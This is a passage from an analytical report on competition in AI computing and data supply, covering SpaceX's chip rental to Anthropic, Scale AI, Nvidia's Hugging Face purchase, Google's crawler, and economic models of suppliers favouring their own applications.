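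SpaceX currently does far better by renting computing power to its rival than by using it for Grok. That would change only if Grok had many more users as well as a better model. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored about as well as one of OpenAI's best models in August. Yet three months later, SpaceX was still earning more from renting out computing power than from Grok.

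Anthropic's rent protects it less if SpaceX can easily replace it as a customer. If other customers are as easy to find as SpaceX told the regulator, turning Anthropic away would cost SpaceX only the difference between the two rents. Doing so could then be profitable even if Grok were only moderately popular. However, few companies could pay $3.1 billion a month, and most of those that could, such as Microsoft and Google, also compete with Grok. Renting them the chips Anthropic uses would strengthen one rival while weakening another. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has slowed Anthropic's service or used its confidential information.

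Tighter capacity could lead SpaceX either to keep renting out its chips or to reclaim them. If every developer is short of chips, rents rise too, and SpaceX has even more reason to keep renting them out. It has a reason to reclaim them if Grok's needs grow faster than the rent, for example because new data centres arrive late while SpaceX is training a large model. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported a change of approach that could cause such delays. But Musk expects at least 13 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts running in September 2026, and thinks Anthropic may want another 10, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

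### What 90 days' notice means for a tenant

A large data centre can take years to build, so a tenant that received notice would have to find capacity already running elsewhere. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits when it got access to Colossus. If Anthropic lost that access and found no replacement, it would probably have to lower the limits.

Some of the capacity that might replace Colossus is uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. Payments are only a rough guide to when chips arrive, but they suggest that most of this capacity will not be ready until well after January, when SpaceX could give notice.

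SpaceX can also use the clause to raise the price, and Musk has said that the lease might be renewed for more, the same or less. If losing the chips would cost Anthropic $4 billion a month in profit until it found others, SpaceX could demand up to $4 billion a month instead of $3.1 billion by threatening to give notice. SpaceX would then profit from Claude's success without helping Grok, so it would have less reason to drive Anthropic out. Anthropic would still have less to spend on research and on its own data centres.

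Anthropic can use the same clause to leave. It told investors that short-term computing costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts, and that it plans to replace the short-term capacity as its own leased data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX contracts first. If chips become easier to find in 2027, Anthropic could demand a lower rent. If it then gave notice, SpaceX would have 90 days to find another tenant or enough work for Grok.

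## Scale AI, Hugging Face and Google's crawler: competitors that control access to data

AI developers need data as well as computing power, and a competitor may own the supplier of either. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other laboratories. Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes its own Nemotron models, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models and datasets. Google's search engine collects web pages that Google's AI products also use.

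A supplier's owner can harm rivals by limiting what they get or by using what it learns about them. Even if it does neither, its ownership can harm rivals if they stop trusting a good supplier and leave.

### Scale AI

Scale hires people to write examples for AI models, grade the models' answers and correct their mistakes. To do this, it has to know what a laboratory wants its model to learn. Suppose a laboratory orders 20,000 difficult tax questions with worked solutions, for delivery by March. Scale can infer that the model is weak on tax, that the laboratory may be planning a product for accountants, and that it will probably train the model in the spring. If the order asks people to choose between two answers from an unreleased model, those people also see how good the model is. A labelling firm can therefore see what a laboratory is trying to teach its model, which a cloud company cannot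 tell from how much computing power the laboratory uses and when.

Some of this information has already been exposed. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were manuals, marked confidential by Google, for improving the chatbot it once called Bard. Poor security caused the exposure, not Meta, but the documents show how much detail a labelling firm holds.

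Earlier that month, Meta had agreed to pay $14.3 billion for its 49% stake in Scale, which valued the company at $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale promised to stay independent and keep protecting customers' data, and Meta's shares carry no votes. But Wang is now both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). A chairman can normally ask about a company's largest contracts, even if its biggest shareholder has no vote.

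Several customers soon moved to reduce or end their work with Scale. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year but now intended to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also looking to reduce their work with Scale. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was ending its work with the company too, but it had begun doing so months before the deal because it wanted more specialised data. Meta's investment therefore cannot explain all of Scale's lost business.

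No public evidence shows that Meta obtained or used another customer's secrets through Scale, but customers could have good reason to leave without proof. In an invented example, a laboratory pays Scale $200 million a year, and getting the same work from another firm would cost 10% more, or $20 million, including the time spent teaching new workers its standards. If a leak of its plans to Meta would cost it $1 billion, the laboratory should leave if it thinks the chance of a leak in any year is above 2%. Scale would struggle to persuade it that the risk is lower, because misuse would be almost invisible. For example, Meta might just start working on tax questions a few months earlier than it otherwise would have.

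Scale has since turned towards other customers. It cut about 14% of its staff in July 2025. A year later it named Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment as a shift towards selling AI to ordinary businesses. 新浪财经 lists Scale's customers as the consultancy EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves frontier laboratories, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business.

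Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team helps. If that is current, both companies either kept some work at Scale or came back, and the 2025 break was less complete than it seemed at the time.

As with chips, comparing Meta's rivals with Scale's other customers would help show how much business Scale lost because of distrust of Meta. If the rivals cut their spending at Scale after June 2025 while hospitals and carmakers did not, distrust would be the most likely reason.

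### Hugging Face

Developers use Hugging Face to publish AI models and datasets and to download other people's. According to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), the site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it. Developers also rely on its free software to download and run models with a few lines of code. Without it, someone comparing five models might have to write separate code for each. *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (Euronews, 2026) points out that the site could be especially useful to European companies that cannot afford to train models on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

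On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would be used to retain employees. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be the central issue for competition authorities. The promise matters because Nvidia earns far more from chips than from models. An open model can in principle run on any company's chips, but someone has to write and tune the code for each type of chip, and Hugging Face's engineers do some of that work.

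Nvidia could keep all rival chips on the list of supported hardware but assign fewer engineers to them. If a popular new model ran well on Nvidia's chips at release but on AMD's only six weeks later, many developers would choose Nvidia's, even though Nvidia had refused AMD nothing. AMD would then have less money to improve its chips, and laboratories would find it harder to bargain with Nvidia by threatening to buy elsewhere.

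Outsiders could check whether Nvidia keeps this part of its promise by taking the 100 most downloaded new models each month and recording how many days pass before each one runs properly on AMD's chips and Google's TPUs. They would have to start before the purchase closes to have a baseline.

Nvidia would also gain information. Hugging Face can see which models are gaining users before most other people notice. Some companies also use it to store unpublished models, which would put them in a similar position to Scale's customers. But most of what the site holds is public, so its typical user has less confidential information at risk.

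Competitors' ability to copy models limits what Nvidia could do with Hugging Face. Many open models have licences that allow anyone to host them, so a competitor could offer the most popular ones within days. Users would take longer to move, because a lot of existing software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By late October it had not publicly issued a "second request", a formal demand for documents that prevents companies from closing a deal until they comply. 方 infers that officials were still gathering information and had not yet tried to block or change the purchase. The questions overlap with a wider investigation of Nvidia's business practices that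 began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, as 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The wider investigation also covers Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so its record there may help officials judge its promise about Hugging Face.

The first obstacle in Europe is that the European Commission may not have the power to review the purchase. Under the usual rule, at least two of the companies in a deal must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million a year, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

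The Commission got around this in 2024, when Italy asked it to examine Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their chips. The Commission approved the deal, but Nvidia went to court to argue that the Commission should never have reviewed it. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review the Hugging Face purchase at a member state's request.

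European regulators are already studying Nvidia's promise of neutrality, and ten civil-society organisations have written to competition authorities asking for an investigation. The organisations argue that European developers might become less dependent on American models but end up dependent on American chips. Bologa also writes, without giving details, that Nvidia is seeking exclusive arrangements that would tie the site to its own products. Such arrangements would be hard to reconcile with the promise.

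### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia sells chips to most frontier laboratories and owns shares in several. Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, lists Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. Jing argues that Nvidia has a reason to supply these companies before their competitors when chips are scarce, but finds no public evidence that it has done so.

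A small ownership stake can influence who gets chips when price does not. Suppose Nvidia has $1 billion worth of chips to sell, and two laboratories want them. Nvidia owns 2% of the first laboratory and none of the second. The chips would raise the first laboratory's value by $2 billion, so Nvidia's shares would gain $40 million. If the second laboratory offers 5% more for the chips, Nvidia does better by selling to it, because the extra $50 million exceeds the gain on its shares. But if Nvidia charges both the same price, the $40 million is enough to make it choose the first.

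Nvidia's investments in competing laboratories partly offset its incentive to favor any one of them. If it moved chips from Anthropic to OpenAI, one investment would gain value while another lost it. Jing worries about small and non-profit developers, which have more reason to fear being supplied last. But Nvidia would gain little by deliberately withholding chips from them, since they take few customers from the laboratories it has invested in. If they run short of chips, the more likely reason is that larger customers order earlier and in greater quantities.

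Jing goes too far in arguing that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour the companies it has invested in. Directors have wide discretion to decide what serves shareholders, and customers who felt cheated could buy more chips from AMD or Google.

Even proven favouritism might be legal in the United States. The Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* made judges reluctant to tell a monopolist whom it must supply. As Jing explains, a plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable sales solely to harm competitors. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell every chip it makes at full price, so it gives up no profitable sales by choosing one customer over another.

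The Justice Department may learn more about how Nvidia makes these choices. According to 鲍, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia has licensed. That is a separate accusation, because Nvidia could make such an offer whether or not it owned shares in the customer. But investigators would need allocation records to test it, and those records would also show which laboratories had waited longest.

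### Google's crawler

Search engines use programs called crawlers to fetch web pages. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, made about half of all crawler visits to websites in May 2025, according to figures cited in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google uses the pages Googlebot collects for ordinary search results, AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and AI Mode, which answers questions in the style of a chatbot.

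Google's AI can use a page in two main ways. A model can train on the page, or it can look the page up when a user asks a question and base its answer on it, which is called grounding. Since 2023, publishers have been able to keep their pages out of training for Gemini through a setting called Google-Extended, but that setting did not cover AI Overviews. To stay out of AI Overviews, a publisher could block Googlebot, which would also remove its pages from search. It could also forbid Google to show any extract from a page, but then the page's ordinary search result would lose its preview text and attract fewer readers.

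Suppose a newspaper earns $10 million a year from readers who arrive through Google. AI Overviews reduce that to $7 million, because some people read the summary and don't click through. If the newspaper blocks Googlebot, it loses the remaining $7 million, so it lets Google use its articles for free. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so the newspaper can block the training crawler without losing readers. OpenAI then has to pay for the articles or do without them.

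Google can therefore get for free material that its rivals may have to buy. Publishers, like the comparison sites in Google Shopping, cannot easily replace the visitors Google sends them. But Google's advantage over rival AI developers comes from the data it collects from publishers, not from where it places those developers on a page.

It is unclear how much this advantage affects the quality of AI models. Rivals can often get the same facts from other sites, and a model needs many kinds of data besides news articles. The advantage probably matters most for questions about recent events, since last year's training data cannot cover yesterday's election.

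In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google that covers web publishers' pages and the videos people upload to YouTube, which Google owns (European Commission, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it gives itself privileged access to this content that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. YouTube may be the stronger example of privileged access, because its terms forbid other companies from collecting its videos automatically without permission. The Current (2025) reports that the Commission was also concerned that publishers could not refuse AI use of their work without losing access to Google Search.

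Britain acted sooner. The CMA had decided in October 2025 that Google held a powerful enough position in search to need special rules, and on 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to do the following:

- Let publishers withhold their search content from both training and grounding, inside and outside search.
- Avoid demoting publishers that do this, or displaying their ordinary search results differently.
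- Explain how it uses publishers' content in AI, and give them figures on how users interact with it.
- Take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately.

Google also may not retaliate by demoting a publisher's pages in other countries.

Many publishers had asked the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and see for themselves which one had visited. Google replied that this would be extremely disruptive and bring consumers no real benefit. The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the new controls but cost more, partly because every website would have to serve pages to an additional crawler. It also pointed out that Google could still pass pages collected for search to an AI system internally, so the CMA would have to check what happens inside Google under either approach.

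Most of the British order was due to take effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI features in search, because that takes more engineering work. It must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, including on how many publishers use the controls. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

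The opt-out gives the newspaper a choice but perhaps not much bargaining power. If only this newspaper withdraws its articles, Google can summarise the same news from other papers. Readers still stop at the summary, and the newspaper still loses most of the $3 million. It would do better if many publishers withdrew at once, or if it had reporting that Google could not find elsewhere.

How much the order helps rival AI developers also depends on how many publishers withdraw. Google would keep getting content for free unless enough of them withdrew that it had to pay, as its rivals do. The CMA plans to look at whether Google starts making deals with publishers, which would be a better sign of their bargaining power than the number that change a setting.

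EU officials have sent publishers a questionnaire about the same opt-out. Answers were due by 28 August 2026 and may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In France, where Google launched AI Overviews on 22 July, a press association asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for using its members' work. Five other groups of French publishers submitted evidence to the EU investigation in October (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

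Because the French launch happened on a known date, 22 July, investigators can compare French publishers' traffic from Google before and after that date with traffic over the same period in a country where nothing changed that week. The summer holidays would distort a comparison within France alone. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

### Which customers can leave

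The companies that depend on Scale, Hugging Face and Google have very different alternatives, which affects the kind of harm they are likely to suffer.

| | Scale AI | Hugging Face | Google's crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Scale could serve Meta's projects first | Nvidia could support rival chips more slowly | Google gets content free that rivals may have to buy |
| Information | Customers' training plans and models' weaknesses | Early signs of popularity; unpublished models | Little, since the pages are public |
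| Customers leaving | Several reportedly cut back in 2025 | Nvidia has not completed the purchase | Few publishers can afford to |
| Public evidence of harm | Lost business, but no proven misuse | None so far | Publishers' complaints; no measured effect on rival AI developers |

Scale's customers could go to other labelling firms, so Meta could not keep much power over them for long. Their departure also hurt Meta. If Scale's value has fallen by a third since the investment, which is only a guess, Meta's stake is worth about $4.7 billion less. A publicly known stake in a labelling firm is also less useful for spying on rivals than a secret one.

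Publishers mostly stay with Google even when they object to its terms. A regulator that waited for them to leave before acting would wait indefinitely, so complaints and traffic figures are better evidence in their case. Hugging Face's users fall in between, since they could move to another site but few would do so over a six-week delay in support for AMD's chips.

Stricter protection of secrets could have kept some of Scale's customers from leaving. If Scale had barred Wang from seeing anything about other laboratories' orders and let an outside auditor verify this, the laboratory in the earlier example might have estimated the risk of a leak at below 2% and stayed. Such protection would not help a developer that has to buy the articles Google gets free, because Google collects them from public web pages without needing anyone's secrets.

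## How the incentives differ across the cases

The table compares the computing and data cases with Google's shopping box, where the evidence of self-preferencing is strongest. The entries on switching are judgements, because none of these companies publishes what share of a rival's lost customers it gains.

| Owner and input | Scarcity | Rival's other suppliers | Would customers switch to the owner? | Owner's stake in the rival | Can outsiders detect unequal treatment? | Documented conduct |
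|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: search visits | Few top positions | None that could replace the visits | Many would | None known | Yes, on the results page | Demoted rivals and promoted its own service |
| Microsoft: Azure chips | High | Several for OpenAI, often one for a start-up | Some would, since Office includes Copilot | Has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic | Only the general order of priority | Served Copilot before Azure's customers |
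| Google: cloud chips and TPUs | High | Several for Anthropic | Many might, since Gemini is a close substitute | 13.4% of Anthropic | Only the general order of priority | Gives DeepMind first claim |
| Amazon: cloud chips | High | Several for Anthropic | Few would choose Nova | 14.6% of Anthropic, plus notes | Hardly | None |
| SpaceX: Colossus | High elsewhere, but Colossus had room | Several, with little to spare | Few would choose Grok | None known | Hardly, beyond the contract terms | Rents to rivals and has cut some of its own projects |
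| Meta (Scale AI): labelled data | Low | Other labelling firms | Some might | None known | Hardly | Customers left, but no proven misuse |
| Nvidia (Hugging Face): model hosting | Low | Other sites, though moving is slow | Many might move from AMD's chips to Nvidia's | None known in AMD | Yes, from the dates of support for new models | None, as the purchase is not complete |
| Google: crawled web pages | Low, except for recent news | Other sites, or licences from publishers | Some might | 13.4% of Anthropic | Partly | Uses pages collected for search in its own AI |

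Of the four computing suppliers, Google has the strongest incentive to hold back a rival and SpaceX the weakest. Amazon's incentive is weaker than its shares alone suggest. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all, although it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less. The notes probably gain value when Anthropic does. If so, Amazon would gain from turning Anthropic away during a shortage only if nearly a quarter or more of the customers Claude lost chose Amazon's own model, Nova.

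Most of the documented conduct is either publicly visible or something an executive chose to describe. The lack of proven mistreatment of computing customers is therefore weak evidence that suppliers treat them fairly. Outsiders can struggle even to confirm who does business with whom. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which appear by name on both sides.

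The closest thing to an open refusal involved data. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft threatened in 2023 to cut off customers of its search index if they used it to build AI tools. Microsoft could not easily have blamed a shortage, because one customer's use of a search index does not leave less for others.

### The Inference Bottleneck model

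The incentive test asks whether a supplier should turn a rival away. In the April 2026 paper *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson instead models a supplier that keeps its rivals as customers but serves them badly. The supplier runs AI models, sells access to them and has its own application, such as a coding assistant. Rival developers build competing applications on the same models. Events happen in this order:

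1. The supplier sets an access fee, and a quality of service for its own application and for each rival.
2. Rivals see the terms and decide whether to use the service.
3. The developers decide how much to invest in their applications and what to charge, and each user picks one application or none.

Quality here includes response speed, reliability, usage limits and access to features. Slightly slower service is harder to spot than a higher price, and the supplier can blame it on heavy demand, safety checks or abuse prevention, as Besanson points out in a companion essay with Marcelo Celani. The supplier also keeps collecting fees from rivals that are, in the essay's phrase, "living but not thriving".

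The supplier gives its own application better service when

*αmx*(1 − *x* + *y*) > *fρη*/*q*

The letters differ from the paper's, to avoid confusion with the incentive test.

- *α* is the share of an application's quality that depends on the supplier's service, as opposed to the developer's own work.
- *m* is the supplier's profit on each user of its own application.
- *x* is the supplier's share of users, and *y* is each rival's share.
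- *f* is the access fee each rival pays.
- *ρ* is the probability that a rival uses the service.
- *η* measures how strongly rivals react to quality. If it is 2, a 1% cut in quality drives away about 2% of them.
- *q* is the quality that rivals get, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A supplier's incentive to favor its own application depends on how the gain from drawing users to that application, by improving its service or worsening the rivals', compares with the fees the supplier loses when rivals leave.

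In a worked example, the supplier has 40% of users, four rivals have 10% each, and the remaining 20% use none of them. The model's pricing rule then makes *m* about 1.67. The other values are taken from the paper, with *α* at 0.8, *f* at 0.15 and *ρ* at 0.5. With *η* at 0.5, rivals get a quality of 0.17. The left side of the condition is 0.37 and the right side is 0.22, so the supplier profits from favouring its own application. If the market shares stay fixed, the results for different values of *η* are as follows.

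| How strongly rivals react (*η*) | Quality for the supplier's application | Quality for rivals | Does the supplier favour itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.17 | Yes, by 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Yes, by 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.36 | No |

The supplier stops favouring itself when *η* reaches about 1.6.

Even in this model, which was built to study foreclosure, most of the gap in the first row arises because the supplier earns more from improving its own application than from improving a rival's. Deliberate harm accounts for only about a sixth of the gap. A supplier that ignored the chance to take its rivals' users by serving those rivals worse would give them 0.19 instead of 0.17.

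Besanson concludes that whenever the condition holds, the supplier's application gets better service than would be best for society, and rival applications get worse service than would be best. Users of the rival applications get lower quality as a result, and quality falls further because the developers of those applications have fewer users to earn money from and so invest less. Some people also switch to the supplier's application only because the others have become worse.

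The second half of that conclusion fails in the worked example. If the five applications had equal shares, the paper's formula would put the best quality at about 0.11, but the rivals in the first row get 0.17. Their quality would fall below 0.11 only if *η* were under about 0.23. An investigator would therefore need to know both how good the rivals' service was and how far it fell short of the supplier's own.

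The paper also estimates quality gaps for real companies, and Google's is the largest, at 0.27. But with the values it lists for Google, the paper's formula cannot produce a gap above 0.16 for any market shares. The ranking of companies is therefore better read as informed judgement than as a result of the model.

### Buying from several suppliers

Besanson's model has only one supplier, but by October 2026 Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Google's guaranteed minimum is less than a third of that. Besanson accounts for alternative suppliers through *η*, and accepts that a supplier has less reason to discriminate when customers can easily move work elsewhere. A laboratory that can send its users' requests to another cloud within hours should have a high *η*.

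If one cloud made Claude slow, Anthropic would also have to move work quickly, without waiting for a contract to expire, because its own customers could react quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic's other suppliers are less help during a shortage, when they may have few chips to spare. Anthropic also owes minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, which weakens any threat to leave. Having several suppliers therefore protects a laboratory most for work it has not yet committed to any of them.

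The model also leaves out shareholdings, so it overstates Google's and Amazon's incentive to harm Anthropic. The paper describes Microsoft as having no model of its own, which is no longer true.

Anthropic's business resembles the model more closely than chip rental does, because Anthropic sells access to Claude to coding tools such as Cursor, which compete with its own Claude Code. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the complaints as claims to test, since a shortage or a change in users' workloads could look the same from outside. Jing says that SpaceX has since bought Cursor. If so, Anthropic supplies models to a SpaceX product while SpaceX supplies chips to Anthropic, and each could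 retaliate against the other.

### Why shut out a rival that pays?

From the 1950s onwards, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago developed the argument that even a monopolist would gain nothing by excluding rivals from an input. It is often called the single-monopoly-profit argument.

In a simple example, one company owns every AI chip. It can supply the computing for a task at a cost of $10, and customers will pay $100 for the finished work. Its own model adds $30 in other costs, so it earns $60 by doing the work itself. A rival's model adds only $20, so the rival could pay up to $80 for the computing. If the chip owner charges $80, it earns $70. Excluding the rival would cost the chip owner $10, because it can already collect the whole monopoly profit in the price of the computing.

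SpaceX comes closest to behaving this way, because it earns far more by renting chips to Anthropic than it could by giving them to Grok. The argument also exposes a weakness in Besanson's model, in which the supplier chooses the access fee but the proof treats it as fixed. If the same share of rivals stayed, doubling the fee in the first row of the example would cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.07, because a supplier that can charge more has more to lose by driving customers away.

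Economists have found several exceptions, and they fit computing power to different degrees.

The argument fails if the supplier cannot raise its price. Google charged nothing for its ordinary search listings, so it could not collect the comparison sites' profit by charging them more. A cloud company with a ten-year, fixed-price contract has a milder version of this problem. If chips become more valuable in the third year, it cannot charge more for those it has promised, and may prefer to deliver them late. This exception fits long computing contracts well, unless they let the price change or penalise delay.

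A customer may also become a competitor in the supplier's own market. A laboratory that makes enough money using rented chips can lease data centres or design its own chips, and the supplier then loses future rental income. Anthropic's plan to lease its own data centres makes this a practical concern for Google and Amazon.

Another exception is a customer that cannot afford the full price today. A young laboratory might be worth $10 billion in ten years but have only $50 million in the bank. A supplier that insisted on cash would collect little of that future value and might prefer to build a competing product. The supplier can avoid this problem by taking shares in the laboratory. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic have this effect, whatever the companies' reasons for investing. This exception therefore applies mainly to small developers in which no supplier wants to invest.

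The argument also assumes a monopoly, and no cloud company has one. A supplier with competitors cannot charge the monopoly price, but it may still gain by making a rival's computing more expensive. If Google stopped selling to Anthropic, the remaining suppliers would face one less competitor and could raise their prices. Claude would then cost more to run, and Gemini could win customers. Besanson cites 1990 work by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop showing that foreclosure can be profitable even when the input is not strictly essential. Of all the exceptions, this one best fits a shortage, when the other suppliers have little spare capacity to undercut each other.

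The last exception concerns secrecy. A monopolist that negotiates privately with each customer cannot convince the first that it won't sell to others later, so the first customer offers to pay less. Excluding outside customers solves this problem. Cloud contracts are private, but a laboratory that fears competition from OpenAI gains little if Google alone stops supplying OpenAI, because Microsoft, Amazon and others would continue.

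### The case against worrying

Joint ownership of chips and models can also lower prices. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre often sceptical of new competition rules, lists an end to "double marginalization" among the benefits of joint ownership. Double marginalization occurs when two firms in a supply chain each add a markup.

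In a hypothetical market, the computing for a task costs $20. A price of zero would attract 100 customers, and each extra dollar would drive one away. An independent cloud company would charge a laboratory $60, and the laboratory would charge its customers $80 and serve 20 of them. A company that owned both businesses would charge customers $60 and serve 40. It would earn $1,600, compared with $1,200 for the two separate firms combined, so customers and shareholders would both be better off.

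Large computing contracts may already provide much of the saving expected from common ownership. A laboratory that owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips has no reason to count that payment as a cost of serving one more customer. Ownership can also tie a business to the wrong model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) formally analyses a merger between a developer and the company using its model, and finds that the merged firm invests more in adapting the model because it pays no licence fee. But if the firm must use its own model, it cannot switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt.

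ICLE also cites the American judge Amit Mehta's refusal to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser. He reasoned that Google's competitors promote their own AI in the same way and that a ban would weaken Google against them. A good position also does not guarantee success, since Meta's assistant had less than 1% of the market in January 2026 despite being inside WhatsApp. These examples are less useful for judging chip allocation, because promoting Gemini in Chrome does not use up anything that another laboratory needs.

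The sceptics' best evidence on computing is the customers' success. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.28 billion, while it rented most of its computing from competitors. Meyers and Bourreau argue that the large clouds have on balance helped competition, because developers can rent expensive chips instead of buying them. They also found little evidence that partnerships had unduly limited developers' choices. Suppliers would also risk a lot of revenue by driving such customers away.

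This is persuasive for the largest laboratories, although it doesn't show how much faster they would have grown with more chips. The rent Anthropic pays gives SpaceX a reason to treat Anthropic well, but Jing worries that SpaceX may also avoid competing directly with Anthropic because it earns so much from Anthropic's success. A better Grok could take customers from Claude and reduce the demand for SpaceX's chips.

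### Developers with one supplier

A small developer has much less protection. Meyers and Bourreau list the clouds that 13 AI developers used in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each used at least two. Five smaller developers used only one, and three of them depended on a company that also builds models: Midjourney on Google, Mistral on Microsoft and Stability AI on Amazon. The other two rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. The list leaves out developers' own machines and public supercomputers, so some of the five may have had more choice than it shows.

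Changing suppliers is expensive for a small company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes customers that have fitted their data, security procedures and staff training to one cloud. In one version of Besanson's model, a supplier treats such dependent rivals well at first, then lets the service get worse once they rely on it. For example, a start-up might earn $5 million a year with either of two suppliers, but switching would cost it $2 million. If it considered only one year's earnings, its current supplier could worsen the service until those earnings fell to $3 million before switching made financial sense. Anthropic has already adapted its software to several kinds of chip, so moving some of its work costs it far less.

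Large customers also have bargaining power that small ones lack. They can negotiate delivery dates and penalties, and other big buyers notice if a supplier lets a large customer down. A start-up that spends $200,000 a year usually has to accept the standard terms, and few people will hear about it if the service is poor.

No cloud provider would gain much by singling out one small start-up, because the start-up has few customers to win over. Small developers are more likely to suffer from a policy that covers all of them. If a provider gives its own coding assistant a new feature three months before outsiders get it, that one decision may disadvantage hundreds of start-ups. None of them pays enough in fees to deter the provider by threatening to leave, as Anthropic might. The provider may still profit from the policy even if a few dozen do leave.

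Small developers can turn to clouds that build no competing models. Nvidia has invested in some of these companies and given them early access to its new chips, which Meyers and Bourreau count as a sign of growing competition. But Microsoft has also rented capacity from CoreWeave, one of these clouds, so in a shortage small developers have to compete with the large clouds for independent capacity. Public supercomputers usually offer access for a limited time, which can be enough to train a model but not to run a product that customers use every day.

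Start-ups can at least check some of the service they get. In their essay, Besanson and Celani propose sending the same requests through a supplier's own application and through the access it sells to outsiders. Investigators would look into a difference in the slowest response times if it exceeded about 15%, lasted a week and had no documented reason. A start-up could afford to run this test on a finished model. But the supplier's application may use stored answers or extra software that outsiders cannot see, so the start-up would probably need the supplier's records to find out why its service was slower.

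## Rules against discrimination: Europe, Britain and the AI neutrality proposals

A start-up that gets slower service than its supplier's own application usually has no legal right to anything better. European competition law helps only if the supplier is dominant, and American law only if the supplier gave up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. A non-discrimination rule would go further and require a supplier to offer rivals the same terms, speed and quality that similar customers or its own teams get. On 8 December 2026, the European Union brought Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under a law with some duties of this kind. Britain considered binding rules for the same two clouds but has so far accepted promises instead. Researchers have also proposed neutrality rules for AI models.

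### The Digital Markets Act reaches the cloud

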